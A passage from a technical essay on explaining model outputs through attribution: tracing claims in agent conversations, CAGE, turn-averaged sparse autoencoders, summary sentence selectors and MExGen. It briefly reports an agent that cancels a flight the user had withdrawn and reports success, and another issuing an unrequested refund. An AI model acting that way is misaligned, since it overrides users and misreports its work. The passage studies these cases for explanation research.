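The check is still incomplete. The airline's rules determine whether the insurance covers illness, but the recorded conversations leave out the policy document the agent worked from. The instructions for making the reference graphs treat any claim that only restates policy as untraceable. A good explanation would also say that the trace doesn't include the rule.

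A correct trace can make a mistake look justified. In one ConFETTI conversation, the user asks the agent to cancel a flight and a hotel, then changes the request to the hotel only. The agent cancels the flight anyway and reports success. The reference graph leads to the original request, because that is what the agent followed. The explanation "The agent cancelled the flight at the user's request" would match the graph but omit that the user had withdrawn that part of the request.

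For false statements like this one, repeated scoring with averaged attention was much better than a single pass at finding the source of the error (an F1 of 0.66 against 0.16), but no better at finding the evidence that should have prevented it (0.28 against 0.30). A verbaliser would therefore need a separate search for later corrections.

### Who drew the graphs, and whose attention counts

Language models produced all the reference graphs. GPT-5.4 chose the claims, and it and three newer GPT models each traced them by reading the transcripts. Nearly a fifth of GPT-5.4's graphs had formal defects, such as quotations that didn't occur in the cited turn. Tang and colleagues then selected graphs by majority vote, and one of the researchers settled the few claims on which the newer models disagreed. The released graphs have no formal defects.

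Three of the paper's authors also reviewed 100 of GPT-5.4's graphs and accepted 95% as correct or nearly correct. This suggests that obvious errors are rare, but related models may share subtler ones, and no person drew a graph from scratch.

The graphs also record where a careful reader would say the information came from. If the agent had promised the refund without using the insurance record, a reader would probably still draw the same graph. Tang and colleagues accept that their scores measure agreement with an annotation standard, not with the model's internal causes. The benchmark is therefore closer to measuring support than influence.

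When the agent is a closed model, the attention scores also have to come from a different model. Every main TauBench result uses the attention of a small open model reading what GPT-4.1 wrote. To test this substitution, Tang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B regenerate the agent's turns and then trace their own text. Repeated scoring still did clearly better, with Llama's F1 for links at 83.0 against 52.5 on ConFETTI and 58.7 against 32.1 on TauBench.

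However, the replay was easier than the original task. The two models reproduced only about half of the tool calls, and the test kept only claims whose whole path they had regenerated, which favored short paths. The test also can't show that Llama's attention resembles GPT-4.1's, so an explanation of a closed agent should name the model that supplied the scores.

For turns that Llama had written itself, attention computed by replaying the finished transcript almost exactly matched the attention during writing, as long as the replay included the original system prompt. Without the prompt, the three top-ranked turns were the same for at most one turn in twelve. Anyone who traces a claim from a transcript without the system prompt may therefore get a quite different ranking.

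Tang and colleagues did not test conversations without tools. Nearly all the long paths in their benchmark run through tool calls, so it is uncertain how well the method would trace, say, a piece of advice that develops over twenty turns.

### Revealing the conversation step by step

Another way to credit an early source is to score it before later turns have absorbed it. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, show the model the history one step at a time and record how much each step $C_i$ raises the log-probability of the agent's final action $a$:

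$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_i) - \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_{i-1})$$

They then look inside the highest-scoring steps for the sentences that matter most. In one example, a customer asks about a delayed shipment and the agent issues a refund that nobody requested. The scores point to a stored memory that earlier refunds had earned high ratings.

In the airline conversation, the health reason would get its credit before turn 24 appeared. But the credit depends on the order of the turns. The insurance record might have little effect on the claim until the passenger mentions an illness, and that mention would then get the credit for both.

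Qian and colleagues tested only eight conversations, which they constructed themselves. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared the approach with leave-one-out on 1,349 agent histories, using labels that language models helped produce. When other steps separated the cause from the action, step-by-step scoring ranked the right cause first in 47% of ordinary tasks, compared with 12% for leave-one-out. For refusals, step-by-step scoring dropped to 13%, while leave-one-out reached 45%. Neither method is reliable enough for a verbaliser to name a single cause with confidence.

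### Adding up influence within one answer

The same problem arises within a single turn when a model reasons in writing before it answers. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* addresses it with a method called CAGE, which scores each generated sentence against the prompt and the generated sentences before it. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that each sentence's incoming scores add up to 1. It then multiplies the scores along each path back to the prompt and adds the products.

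As a constructed example, suppose a prompt states that tickets cost $12, that a family needs four, and that booking adds a $5 fee. The model writes "Four tickets cost $48" and then "The total is $53". The incoming scores are these:

| | Price | Number of tickets | Fee | "Four tickets cost $48" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Four tickets cost $48" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | – |
| "The total is $53" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

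A one-pass method looks only at the direct scores for the total, so the fee seems six times as important as the price. But the price also works through the intermediate sentence, and its full score is

$$0.05 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.35$$

The number of tickets also gets 0.35, and the fee stays at 0.3. If $A$ is the table of direct scores for all the sentences, with a row of zeros for each prompt sentence, then $A(I-A)^{-1}$ gives the same sum for every sentence at once, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

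Adding the indirect paths improved all five scoring methods in every deletion test, by an average of 11% on two of the datasets and 16% on math problems. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies the same idea to models that read images as well as text.

CAGE can't show which sentences made the answer less likely. It gives them a score of zero, because negative scores would cancel out along the paths and make the totals unstable. Liang and colleagues keep negative scores by scoring the reasoning and the answer together as one output, so an effect on the reasoning counts directly. But the resulting scores are for the whole response, not the one claim a reader may want to check.

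CAGE's totals also don't show the path the influence took through earlier steps. That path is usually more useful in a written explanation, because "the total came from the $48, which came from the price and the number of tickets" is easier to check than "the price accounts for 35% of the influence on the total".

### One set of features per turn

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) links patterns inside the model, whereas Tokengeist and CAGE link pieces of text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into *features*, each of which ideally responds to one recognizable thing, such as a topic or a tone. Most SAEs do this for every token, so the graphs linking these features become enormous in long conversations. Der and colleagues first average the activity over a whole turn,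 so each turn has one set of features, whatever its length. They estimate that the graph for a conversation of ten turns and 250 tokens needs about 5,000 nodes across four layers instead of 128,000.

They used this to study a 14-turn conversation in which a model first refused requests, then complied, and ended up repeating itself. A program reduced the graph from 7,239 nodes to about 1,300, and the researchers picked out by hand a chain that ran from features for AI safety disclaimers and nuclear weapons, through a feature for attempts to override safety rules, to a feature for repetitive text. A graph built from token features led to "chemical compound names" and "JSON" instead.

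The chain makes a better story, but this is evidence only that it is plausible. The researchers also chose both the conversation and the chain. They ran a more objective test by strengthening one feature throughout a turn and measuring the change in another. Across 300 conversations, the strongest links nearly always predicted the direction of the change. Their predictions of its size were less accurate than those from links between token features, and became less accurate as conversations grew longer. The longest conversations tested had six turns, so the 14-turn case is well outside the tested range.

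Another test used a system prompt with twelve paragraphs and eight questions, each aimed at one paragraph. Each question raised its intended paragraph's share of the influence, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points over a neutral question. With the neutral question, the paragraph about the assistant's name had 20.2% of the influence, while the one about math had 6.2%. A verbaliser that named the paragraph with the largest share could easily pick the wrong one, so it should report the change in share instead.

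Claude wrote the label for each feature in these graphs after seeing the 25 texts that activated it most, so a label describes what the feature usually responds to and may not fit the turn in question. *ADAG* (2026) automates a similar labeling step for groups of features and scores the descriptions that language models write.

Averaging also loses detail. Given a list of feature labels, a language model picked the matching text out of ten 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% of the time with the best token features. In the airline conversation, turn-averaged features might show that turn 9 was about travel insurance, but probably not whether this passenger had any. They are better suited to explaining why a conversation changed character than to checking a promise about a refund.

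## Explaining why a sentence was selected for a summary

An extractive summary contains only sentences copied from the source, so explaining it means explaining why those sentences were chosen. Someone who asks why one sentence was included often also wants to know why another was left out. The program that chooses the sentences, called the selector, usually scores each sentence and then picks a set that fits a length limit, often with a penalty for repetition.

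Unlike attribution scores, a selector's scores are part of how it chooses sentences. An explanation that correctly reports those scores and the rule for using them is therefore faithful to the selector as well as to the scores. It may still not explain where the scores came from.

### When the less relevant sentence wins

The best-known rule against repetition is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), from 1998. It picks one sentence at a time, giving each remaining candidate $s_i$ the score

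$$\lambda \cdot \mathrm{relevance}(s_i) - (1-\lambda)\cdot \max_{s_j \in \hat S}\,\mathrm{overlap}(s_i, s_j)$$

where $\hat S$ is the set of sentences already chosen and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much relevance counts compared with repetition.

Take the four-sentence news item about the Mill Street bridge again, and suppose that a selector with $\lambda = 0.7$ has room for three sentences. It has already picked the council's vote and the engineers' report of cracks. The other two sentences compete for the last place, with these constructed values:

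| Candidate | Relevance | Largest overlap with a chosen sentence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: the shopkeepers' request | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.7 × 0.55 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.355 |
| C: the second inspection | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 × 0.75 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.255 |

The selector picks B. A verbaliser that knew only that the selector looks for relevance might write "B was chosen because it was the most relevant", which is false, since C was more relevant. This is true:

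> The second inspection was more relevant than the shopkeepers' request, but the selector chose the request because the inspection mostly repeated the engineers' report.

An explanation like this is contrastive, meaning it explains why one thing happened instead of another. It is also easy to test by changing the numbers. The summarizer would have selected C if C's overlap had been below about 0.57, or if $\lambda$ had been above 0.8.

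A vaguer explanation, such as "B was relevant and added something new", would get the direction of both influences right and pass the sign check used for tables. But it would fit almost any sentence that MMR selects, so the reader would learn very little from it.

Leave-one-out scoring does badly here. If we delete the engineers' report, the second inspection (C) takes its place in the summary and the shopkeepers' request (B) still comes third. The report therefore seems to have had no influence on the choice of B, although it is the reason B beat C. This happens because deleting a chosen sentence removes the overlap but also frees a place. A better test is to keep the report and switch off the repetition penalty, which makes C win.

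### The same rule in a legal summarizer

*Extractive Summarization of Legal Decisions using Multi-task Learning and Maximal Marginal Relevance* (Agarwal, Xu and Grabmair, 2022) applies maximal marginal relevance to decisions on US veterans' claims for post-traumatic stress disorder. The decisions average 77 sentences, and several sentences often make much the same point. A neural network estimates the probability that each sentence belongs in the summary, which replaces relevance in the formula. The selector then picks five sentences of evidence and reasoning.

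Agarwal and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ separately for six versions of the system and got values from 0.6 to 1. With the numbers from the bridge example, only the version at 0.6 would choose the shopkeepers' request over the second inspection. The version at 0.8 would score them equally, and the other four would choose the second inspection. A justification therefore has to include how heavily repetition counted, though most readers would prefer "repetition counted for little" to "$\lambda$ was 0.9".

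At $\lambda = 1$ the selector has no repetition penalty at all. But that version had already learned to avoid repetition, because its training included a penalty for giving high probabilities to similar sentences. For a decision of $n$ sentences with probabilities $P_i$, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} P_i\,P_j\,\mathrm{sim}(s_i, s_j)$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the similarity of two sentences.

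This makes the probability harder to put into words. A sentence may now score low because it is irrelevant or because it resembles another sentence, and the selection record doesn't show which. The explanation "The network found this sentence less relevant" could therefore be false. A separate penalty for similarity is easier to explain, but Agarwal and colleagues found that the extra training penalty generally improved the summaries, so leaving it out to keep relevance and similarity apart would generally make them worse.

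### Reading a justification back from E-Summ

Khurana and Bhatnagar (2021), in *Investigating Entropy for Extractive Document Summarization*, designed their sentence selector, E-Summ, so that someone could retrace its choices. It uses non-negative matrix factorization, not a neural network, to find topics in a table of which words occur in which sentences. The factorization approximates this table as the product of two smaller ones. The first shows how strongly each word belongs to each topic, and the second shows how strongly each topic figures in each sentence. Neither contains negative numbers, so topics can only add to a sentence and never cancel each other out.

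The selection has five steps:

1. For each topic $i$, calculate the share $h_{ij}$ of its total weight that falls in each sentence $j$. Then calculate the topic's entropy, $-\sum_j h_{ij}\log_2 h_{ij}$, which is high if the weight is spread evenly over many sentences.
2. Take the sentence with the largest share of each topic as a candidate.
3. Score each candidate by adding its topic's entropy to the sentence's own entropy, which is zero if the sentence belongs to only one topic.
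4. Find the combination of candidates with the highest total score that fits the word limit. This is the knapsack problem, named after packing the most valuable items into a bag of fixed size.
5. If there is room left, add the best of the remaining candidates.

Their worked example is a twelve-sentence news report about the illness of Emperor Hirohito of Japan, with four topics and a limit of 100 words. These are the candidates:

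| Candidate | Words | Share of its topic | Closest rival's share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 11: he has received 42 pints of blood | 22 | 45% | 29% | 1.88 |
| Sentence 1: he has lost nearly 40 pounds | 29 | 50% | 33% | 1.80 |
| Sentence 2: he is weaker, but the bleeding may have stopped | 28 | 65% | 14% | 1.76 |
| Sentence 12: the palace won't discuss reports of cancer | 24 | 83% | 12% | 0.81 |

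All four come to 103 words, so step 4 takes the first three, which come to 79. Step 5 then adds sentence 12 after all, which puts the summary three words over the limit. The published justification is a set of tables, but a template could turn it into sentences:

> Sentence 11 had the largest share of its topic, 45%. Sentence 3, about repeated bleeding, was next with 29%. Sentence 11 was also part of the highest-scoring combination that fit within the limit.

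> Sentence 12 was not part of that combination. The program added it to fill the remaining space.

The record also shows why E-Summ left out sentence 6, which repeats that the emperor now weighs about 66 pounds. E-Summ chose sentence 1 over it for the same topic, and has no repetition penalty that could have excluded it.

A freer verbaliser could still misdescribe these numbers. All four candidates have a sentence entropy of zero, so sentence 11's top score of 1.88 is entirely the entropy of its topic. Any other single-topic sentence that had come first in that topic would have received the same score, so it would be wrong to call sentence 11 the most informative sentence on the basis of its score. It would also be wrong to call its topic the most common one, because it occurs in six sentences and sentence 2's topic occurs in eight. Sentence 11's topic has higher entropy because its weight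 is spread more evenly.

The topics don't have names either. Each is a list of words, and "bleeding" appears in two of them, so a label such as "the emperor's blood loss" is the verbaliser's own interpretation.

Being able to read the rule also makes its oddities easier to notice. Step 3 favors sentences that cover several topics, but in a preliminary trial Khurana and Bhatnagar got better summaries from sentences that covered only one.

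E-Summ's summaries are weaker than those of neural systems on some texts. A standard measure, ROUGE-1, counts the words that a summary shares with one written by a person. On articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, E-Summ scored 31, while the neural systems scored 39 to 46. On an older news collection it scored 50, about the same as four neural systems (46 to 52), though those four had been trained on the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles.

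### Selectors that don't record their reasons

A neural selector's record shows which sentences scored higher, but the scores themselves still need explaining. *Neural Summarization by Extracting Sentences and Words* (Cheng and Lapata, 2016) describes an early example. One network reads the whole document, and a second goes through the sentences in order and gives each a probability of selection. That probability depends on the sentence, the rest of the document and the probabilities given to earlier sentences. Earlier programs often scored a sentence by adding up features that people had chosen, such as its length or the words it shared with the title. A verbaliser could list those features to explain the score, but the network's probability has no such parts to list.

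An attribution method can estimate what raised or lowered a sentence's score. To explain why the sentence was selected, it makes more sense to attribute the *difference* between its score and a rival's. A passage that raises both scores equally doesn't affect which sentence is selected, however large its attribution score for either one alone. The choice of method also matters, and *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) examines how attribution methods conflict when applied to summarization.

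Some systems use the selected passages as the explanation. *EASE* (Li, Einolghozati and colleagues, 2021) first extracts evidence from a document and then generates a summary from that evidence alone. The extracted passages show what the summary is based on, but not why the system selected them over others.

Language models that pick sentences on instruction provide even less information for explaining their choices. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) prompts a model to select sentences that "maximize salience and minimize redundancy" and copy them word for word. The prompt allows at most three sentences from a very short document and 14 from one with more than 60. MMR has the same two aims, salience and low redundancy, but this prompt sets no $\lambda$ and doesn't ask the model for scores or runners-up. A verbaliser that explained a choice by its "high salience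 and low redundancy" would only be repeating the instruction.

Asking the model what it considers important is not a reliable substitute. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 13 models by having them summarize the same documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. The researchers assumed that a model drops the least important information first, so they tracked which questions a reader could still answer from each summary. They also asked the models to rate each question's importance directly.

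The models kept very similar information in their summaries from one run to the next (an average correlation of 0.98). But what they kept correlated only weakly with their own ratings of importance, at 0.33 on average and 0.56 for the best model, GPT-4o-mini. In one example about medical trials, models rated the statistical results 4 out of 5 for importance and called them "essential for assessing the validity and reliability of the findings", but the importance score based on what their summaries kept was only 2.5.

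These were ratings of general questions, not explanations of why a model kept a particular sentence, and the models wrote the summaries in their own words. Stronger models also did better, so the gap may be smaller in 2026 models. Still, the example shows that a sensible reason can misdescribe what the model does.

There are two ways to get a better record of the selection. The language model could score every sentence first and leave the choice to an ordinary program that applies MMR. The scores would still need explaining, but the comparison between sentences would be recorded. Or someone could repeat the request, lowering the sentence limit each time. If the model keeps B and drops C when the limit falls from three sentences to two, a verbaliser can report that choice but not the reason for it.

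### The advantage of coming first

Selectors often pick sentences near the beginning of a text. In news this is partly justified, because reporters put the main facts first. But "the selector chose this sentence because it states the main point" and "because it opens the article" are different explanations, and the first will usually sound better.

The preference can enter through the training data. Cheng and Lapata used rules to automatically label which sentences belong in a summary for 200,000 articles. The rules considered, among other things, a sentence's position in the article. A network trained on these labels could learn directly from them to favor sentences in certain positions.

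Language models also tend to select early sentences. Zhang, Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Extractive Summarization via ChatGPT for Faithful Summary Generation*, had GPT-3.5 extract sentences from 1,000 news articles. The sentences it chose came from earlier in the articles than those that best matched the human-written summaries. Adding examples to the prompt made the bias stronger.

More recent evidence suggests that position has only a small effect in summaries that reword the source. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) measured how similar summaries were to each part of the source. Average similarity was 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning, 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle and 0.820 to 0.840 for the end. When the input consists of several documents, their order can also matter, according to *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*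 (2025).

An average position bias doesn't show that position decided a particular choice. To test whether it did, we could move the sentence to the end, run the selector again and see whether it still selects it. This works best for separate documents or product reviews. In a single article, moving a sentence can leave a "he" or "this" without anything to refer to, and the selector may reject it for that reason. The test is unnecessary for E-Summ, because its table of words and sentences contains no information about order.

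### What a justification should include

For the bridge summary, a full justification might read:

> The summary had room for three sentences. The last place went to the shopkeepers' request, which scored 0.355, ahead of the second inspection, which scored 0.255. The second inspection was more relevant but mostly repeated the engineers' report. The order of the sentences in the article made no difference.

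The last sentence is true only if the selector ignores position when it calculates relevance, for example by comparing each sentence with an average of the whole document. Otherwise the verbaliser should report the result of moving the sentence, or state that nobody has tested it. With the veterans' decisions, about 70 sentences would lose, and naming the closest one is probably enough unless the reader asks about another. The scores are worth keeping even for people who dislike numbers, because the scores show whether the choice was close.

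It is uncertain how much readers would gain from this. Few studies have tried to explain sentence selection in words, and none published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested such explanations on readers. The nearest recent work, *An Experimental Study on Generating Plausible Textual Explanations for Video Summarization* (2025), is about video. It uses a model that reads images and text to describe the fragments that most influenced a video summary, then rates the description by how closely it matches a description of the summary. This measures plausibility, and an explanation that simply described the summary again would get the highest score.

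Older tools mostly show where a summary came from. When the user hovers over a summary sentence, *Marvista* (2022), a news reader, looks for the paragraph that shares the most words with that sentence. For an extractive summary, this would only find the original sentence, not explain why the selector picked it.

Norkute, Herger and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Explainable AI*, tested explanations on two legal editors who were checking machine-written summaries of court cases. The summaries used new wording, and the explanations highlighted text in the source. Highlights based on the model's attention saved a median of 37% of the time on each case, while highlights based on wording shared by the summary and the source saved almost no time. The study had only two participants, so it is weak evidence about editors in general.

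More worryingly, the highlights misled editors about how much the model had read. One said that the system had looked at the whole case, which "even if it got it wrong made me trust it more". But the model read only the first 4,800 words of a case, and cases could run to 100 pages. The display gave everything after that point a score of zero, the same as the least important text the model had read. A sentence stating where the model stopped reading would have corrected the misunderstanding.

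Sometimes a simpler selection rule removes the need for an explanation. *ClioQuery* (2022), a tool for searching historical news archives, first used a standard algorithm to pick "important" sentences. It later switched to showing a shortened version of every sentence that mentions the search term, which worked better for users. Showing every match is practical for a search, where the user has already decided what is relevant, but a general summary has to leave most sentences out.

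## Explaining a summary written in new words

Readers can't look up the sentences of an abstractive summary in the source, as they can with an extractive one. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, a system designed to show which parts of a source such a summary depends on. It removes parts of the source and measures how the summary changes. Its output is shaded text, so a verbaliser would still have to write the explanation.

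In one example, a news report mentions "further skeletal remains" and a road called the M54. The summary repeats the phrase about the remains but calls the road a motorway. MExGen gives both passages high scores, while a search for matching words would probably miss the road. But MExGen scores each passage against the whole summary, so the scores don't show that "M54" led to "motorway". A verbaliser could truthfully write that the summary depended on the mention of the M54. To link that mention to the word "motorway", the verbaliser would need a separate score for that word.

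### Turning a changed summary into a number

An attribution method needs a number for how much the output changed. Monteiro Paes and colleagues call the function that supplies it a *scalarizer*. If the model's probabilities are available, MExGen uses the average log-probability of the tokens in the original summary. For a source $x$ and an original summary $y$ of $\ell$ tokens, this is

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

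Averaging makes long and short summaries comparable, but a verbaliser has to multiply the averaged score by the number of tokens before converting it into a change in likelihood. In the bridge example, removing the council's vote lowered the log-probability of the summary by 1.8. The summary has about ten tokens, so MExGen would report 0.18. A verbaliser that converted 0.18 directly would write that the summary became 16% less likely, when it became about one-sixth as likely.

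Many commercial services return only text. In that case the model writes a new summary from the shortened source, and MExGen measures how similar it is to the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried several measures:

- the similarity of the two summaries' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning
- BERTScore, which pairs up the words of the two summaries according to their meaning in context
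- the probability that a second model would write the original summary if it received the new one (in two nearly identical versions)
- the odds that each summary implies the other, according to a model trained to judge implication.

Similarity measures can disagree with log-probability. A similarity measure shows little change when the model merely rewords the summary, but it may also show little change when "will close" becomes "may close", an important difference to anyone who uses the bridge.

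BERTScore and log-probability rank source passages differently enough to affect an explanation. On XSUM, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries, their rankings had a correlation of only 0.58, where 1 means identical rankings. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log-probability where it is available, because its rankings scored best when evaluated with other measures. Otherwise, they suggest BERTScore.

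The models tested with MExGen always chose the most probable next token, so a new summary could differ only because the source had changed. If a chatbot samples its words, a verbaliser would need several new summaries for each deletion before it could write "without this passage, the summary would have been different". MExGen's scores are based on what the model did when a passage was missing, but they also require new runs for every article, which the trained predictor of Rezaee and colleagues avoids.

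### Splitting only the highest-scoring sentences

A long article contains hundreds of phrases, and removing each one separately would take a lot of computation. MExGen scores whole sentences first, so it has to split only the highest-scoring ones. It uses a grammatical parser to cut a sentence into phrases of at most ten words, then rejoins fragments such as a stray preposition.

To decide which sentences to split, it rescales the scores $\xi_s$ so that they run from −1 to 1:

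$$\psi_s = 2\,\frac{\xi_s - \min \xi}{\max \xi - \min \xi} - 1$$

The four sentences in the bridge article scored 1.8, 0.3, −0.4 and 0.1, which rescale to 1, −0.36, −1 and −0.55. With the smallest model they tested, Monteiro Paes and colleagues usually split up to three sentences with rescaled scores of at least one-third. Only the sentence about the vote qualifies here. With larger models they split the top quarter of the sentences, which in this article is also just the sentence about the vote.

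The explanation could then name the phrase about the vote that mattered most, but not the phrase about the cracks, although the summary mentions them. It also could not identify which part of the shopkeepers' request counted against the summary, because the rule selects only high scores. A verbaliser that listed phrases and ignored the unsplit sentences would leave out both the cracks and the request.

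MExGen can compute the scores in several ways. The simplest is leave-one-out, $\xi_s = S(x^o) - S(x^{(s)})$, where $x^o$ is the original source and $x^{(s)}$ is the source without unit $s$.

A second method, C-LIME, removes up to two or three units at a time. Like LIME, it then fits a weight for each unit to the results:

$$\xi = \arg\min_w \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi(z^{(i)})\,\bigl(w^{\top} z^{(i)} - S(x^{(i)})\bigr)^2 + \lambda R(w)$$

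Here $z^{(i)}$ has a 1 for every unit present in the $i$-th altered source $x^{(i)}$ and a 0 for every missing one, $\pi$ is the weight given to each altered source, and $R$ is an optional penalty not used in the experiments. Ordinary LIME makes thousands of altered versions by default, while C-LIME makes five or ten per unit, so an article with 30 units needs 150 to 300 runs.

The third method, L-SHAP, approximates Shapley values by removing only a unit and its close neighbors.

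### When two sentences say the same thing

The choice between leave-one-out and Shapley values can reverse an explanation. Suppose sentences A and B state the same fact, and the model includes the fact in its summary if it sees either of them:

| Sentences present | Fact in the summary (1 = yes) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| A only | 1 |
| B only | 1 |
| Both | 1 |

Removing A from the full text leaves the result at 1, so its leave-one-out score is 1 − 1 = 0, and the same is true of B. For the Shapley value, whichever sentence comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing. Each sentence comes first in half of the orders, so each gets ½(1 + 0) = 0.5. From the leave-one-out scores, a verbaliser might write:

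> Removing sentence A alone, or sentence B alone, would not have changed the summary.

From the Shapley values, it might write:

> Sentences A and B contributed equally to the summary.

Both statements are true, but readers could easily misunderstand them. Some would conclude from the leave-one-out version that neither sentence mattered, and from the Shapley version that removing one would do half the damage of removing both. The most useful explanation is this:

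> The summary needed one of these two sentences, but either would have been enough.

Neither set of scores is enough to write the explanation. Two irrelevant sentences would also score 0 and 0, and two sentences that each made a separate contribution could also score 0.5 and 0.5. The verbaliser would also need the result with both sentences missing.

The two sentences about cracks in the bridge have leave-one-out scores of only 0.3 and 0.1. But removing both lowers the log-probability by 4.0, so their Shapley values are 2.1 and 1.9 when the rest of the article stays in place.

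MExGen's own methods may miss pairs of units that state the same fact. L-SHAP gives credit to both copies only if they are close together. If C-LIME removes two units at a time and makes five versions of the article per unit, it can test at most 150 of the 435 possible pairs in an article of 30 units. With larger models, MExGen ranks the sentences by leave-one-out alone, so a fact that occurs twice may never reach the phrase stage.

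Full Shapley values would solve this but need many runs, and *TracLLM* (2025) notes that estimates from a few random orders are poor. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) found leave-one-out reasonable on a small compute budget but less accurate. A verbaliser can address the problem with less computation by finding sentences that mean nearly the same thing and removing them together.

Repetition also affects how researchers test attribution methods. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026), a study of long documents with charts and tables, examined an existing procedure for building test questions. The procedure masks each part of a page and filters out ambiguous cases, including repeated information. It kept 68% of the questions whose fact appeared once on the page but only 37% of those whose fact had a copy. A method that handles repeated facts badly could therefore still do well on the resulting test.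 Both groups of questions were small (115 and 30), but the difference is in the expected direction.

The problem also occurs outside text. According to *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), leave-one-out fails when AI agents work together and each has an identical clone, because a clone can always do the missing agent's work.

### Results on news articles

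Monteiro Paes and colleagues used a removal test like the one for LERG, but plotted the change in the summary against the share of the text removed. This *perturbation curve* rises quickly if the scores identify what the model relied on. The table shows the area under the curve for the first 20% of text removed, so higher is better.

| Articles | Model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
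|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | DistilBART | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| XSUM | Flan-UL2 | 17.2 | 17.4 | 16.7 | 13.7 |
| XSUM | Llama-3-8B | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| CNN/*Daily Mail* | DistilBART | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/*Daily Mail* | Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| CNN/*Daily Mail* | Llama-3-8B | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |

PartitionSHAP, from the standard SHAP software, divides the text into spans of tokens and gives every token in a span the same score. It had at least as many model runs as MExGen but did worse in five of the six rows. Areas for different models aren't comparable, because DistilBART's come from log-probabilities and the others from generated text.

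The exception is Flan-UL2 on articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, where PartitionSHAP scored 33.2 and MExGen about 32. Even there, MExGen was ahead for the first 5% of the text, roughly the amount a short explanation would mention. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that PartitionSHAP caught up because it removes larger parts of the text at once. That could especially help with repeated facts, though they didn't test this.

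Leave-one-out came within 1.5 points of the best MExGen method in every row. This might be because repeated facts seldom matter much in news articles, or because C-LIME and L-SHAP also miss most of them. The curve can't show which, because it follows only the order each method gives.

### Asking models to rank their own sources

A simpler approach is to ask the model which passages it used. Monteiro Paes and colleagues gave two models their own summaries along with the articles, divided into numbered sentences and phrases. They asked the models to rank the most important 30% of these units, then tested the rankings with the same curves.

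| Articles | Model | Measure of change | C-LIME | Model's own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | Granite-3.3 | Log-probability | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| XSUM | Granite-3.3 | New text | 15.4 | 12.4 |
| XSUM | DeepSeek-V3 | New text | 12.7 | 10.5 |
| CNN/*Daily Mail* | Granite-3.3 | Log-probability | 17.3 | 7.1 |
| CNN/*Daily Mail* | Granite-3.3 | New text | 11.9 | 8.9 |
| CNN/*Daily Mail* | DeepSeek-V3 | New text | 14.1 | 13.5 |

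C-LIME won every time, by a factor of about two when the measure was log-probability. This comparison favors MExGen, because its scores were computed with the same measure used to grade them, while the models had only the text. The gap was smaller with generated text. On CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, DeepSeek-V3's own ranking and leave-one-out both scored 13.5.

DeepSeek-V3 didn't need any insight into how it wrote the summary to get this result. It may have picked the passages that most resembled the summary, as any other reader could. Having a different model rank the same passages would show whether the model that wrote the summary has an advantage. DeepSeek-V3 is much larger than Granite-3.3 and came closer to C-LIME, so models from 2026 may do better still.

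### Why perceived fidelity is not fidelity

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company. Participants read XSUM articles with DistilBART's summaries and compared pairs of highlighted versions. They chose which version better explained how the model generated the summary and which they preferred.

The BERTScore version beat the log-probability version by 57% to 35% on perceived fidelity and by 64% to 31% on preference. The rest thought the versions were identical. The researchers conclude that, in some cases, nothing may be lost by having access only to the model's text.

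But the participants couldn't see what DistilBART would have written without the highlighted passages, so they could only judge whether the passages looked like plausible sources for the summary. This may favor BERTScore, which responds to changes in meaning, while log-probability also responds to changes in wording that a reader would consider unimportant. In the automatic tests, each version generally did best on its own measure.

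Comparing the attribution methods gives a stronger reason for caution. With DistilBART on XSUM, L-SHAP had the highest area under the curve (13.8), but participants ranked it last for fidelity, significantly below C-LIME, which scored 13.6. Their rankings of C-LIME and PartitionSHAP did not differ significantly, although PartitionSHAP scored only 9.4. So even people who work with language models couldn't reliably recognize which highlights reflected the model's behavior. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the survey measured perception and that the automatic tests measure fidelity more directly.

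Participants also had no clear preference between highlighting whole sentences and highlighting phrases within the most important sentences (44% against 56%, a difference that could be due to chance). If the same is true of written explanations, citing a whole sentence may often be enough.

### Explaining one sentence of a summary

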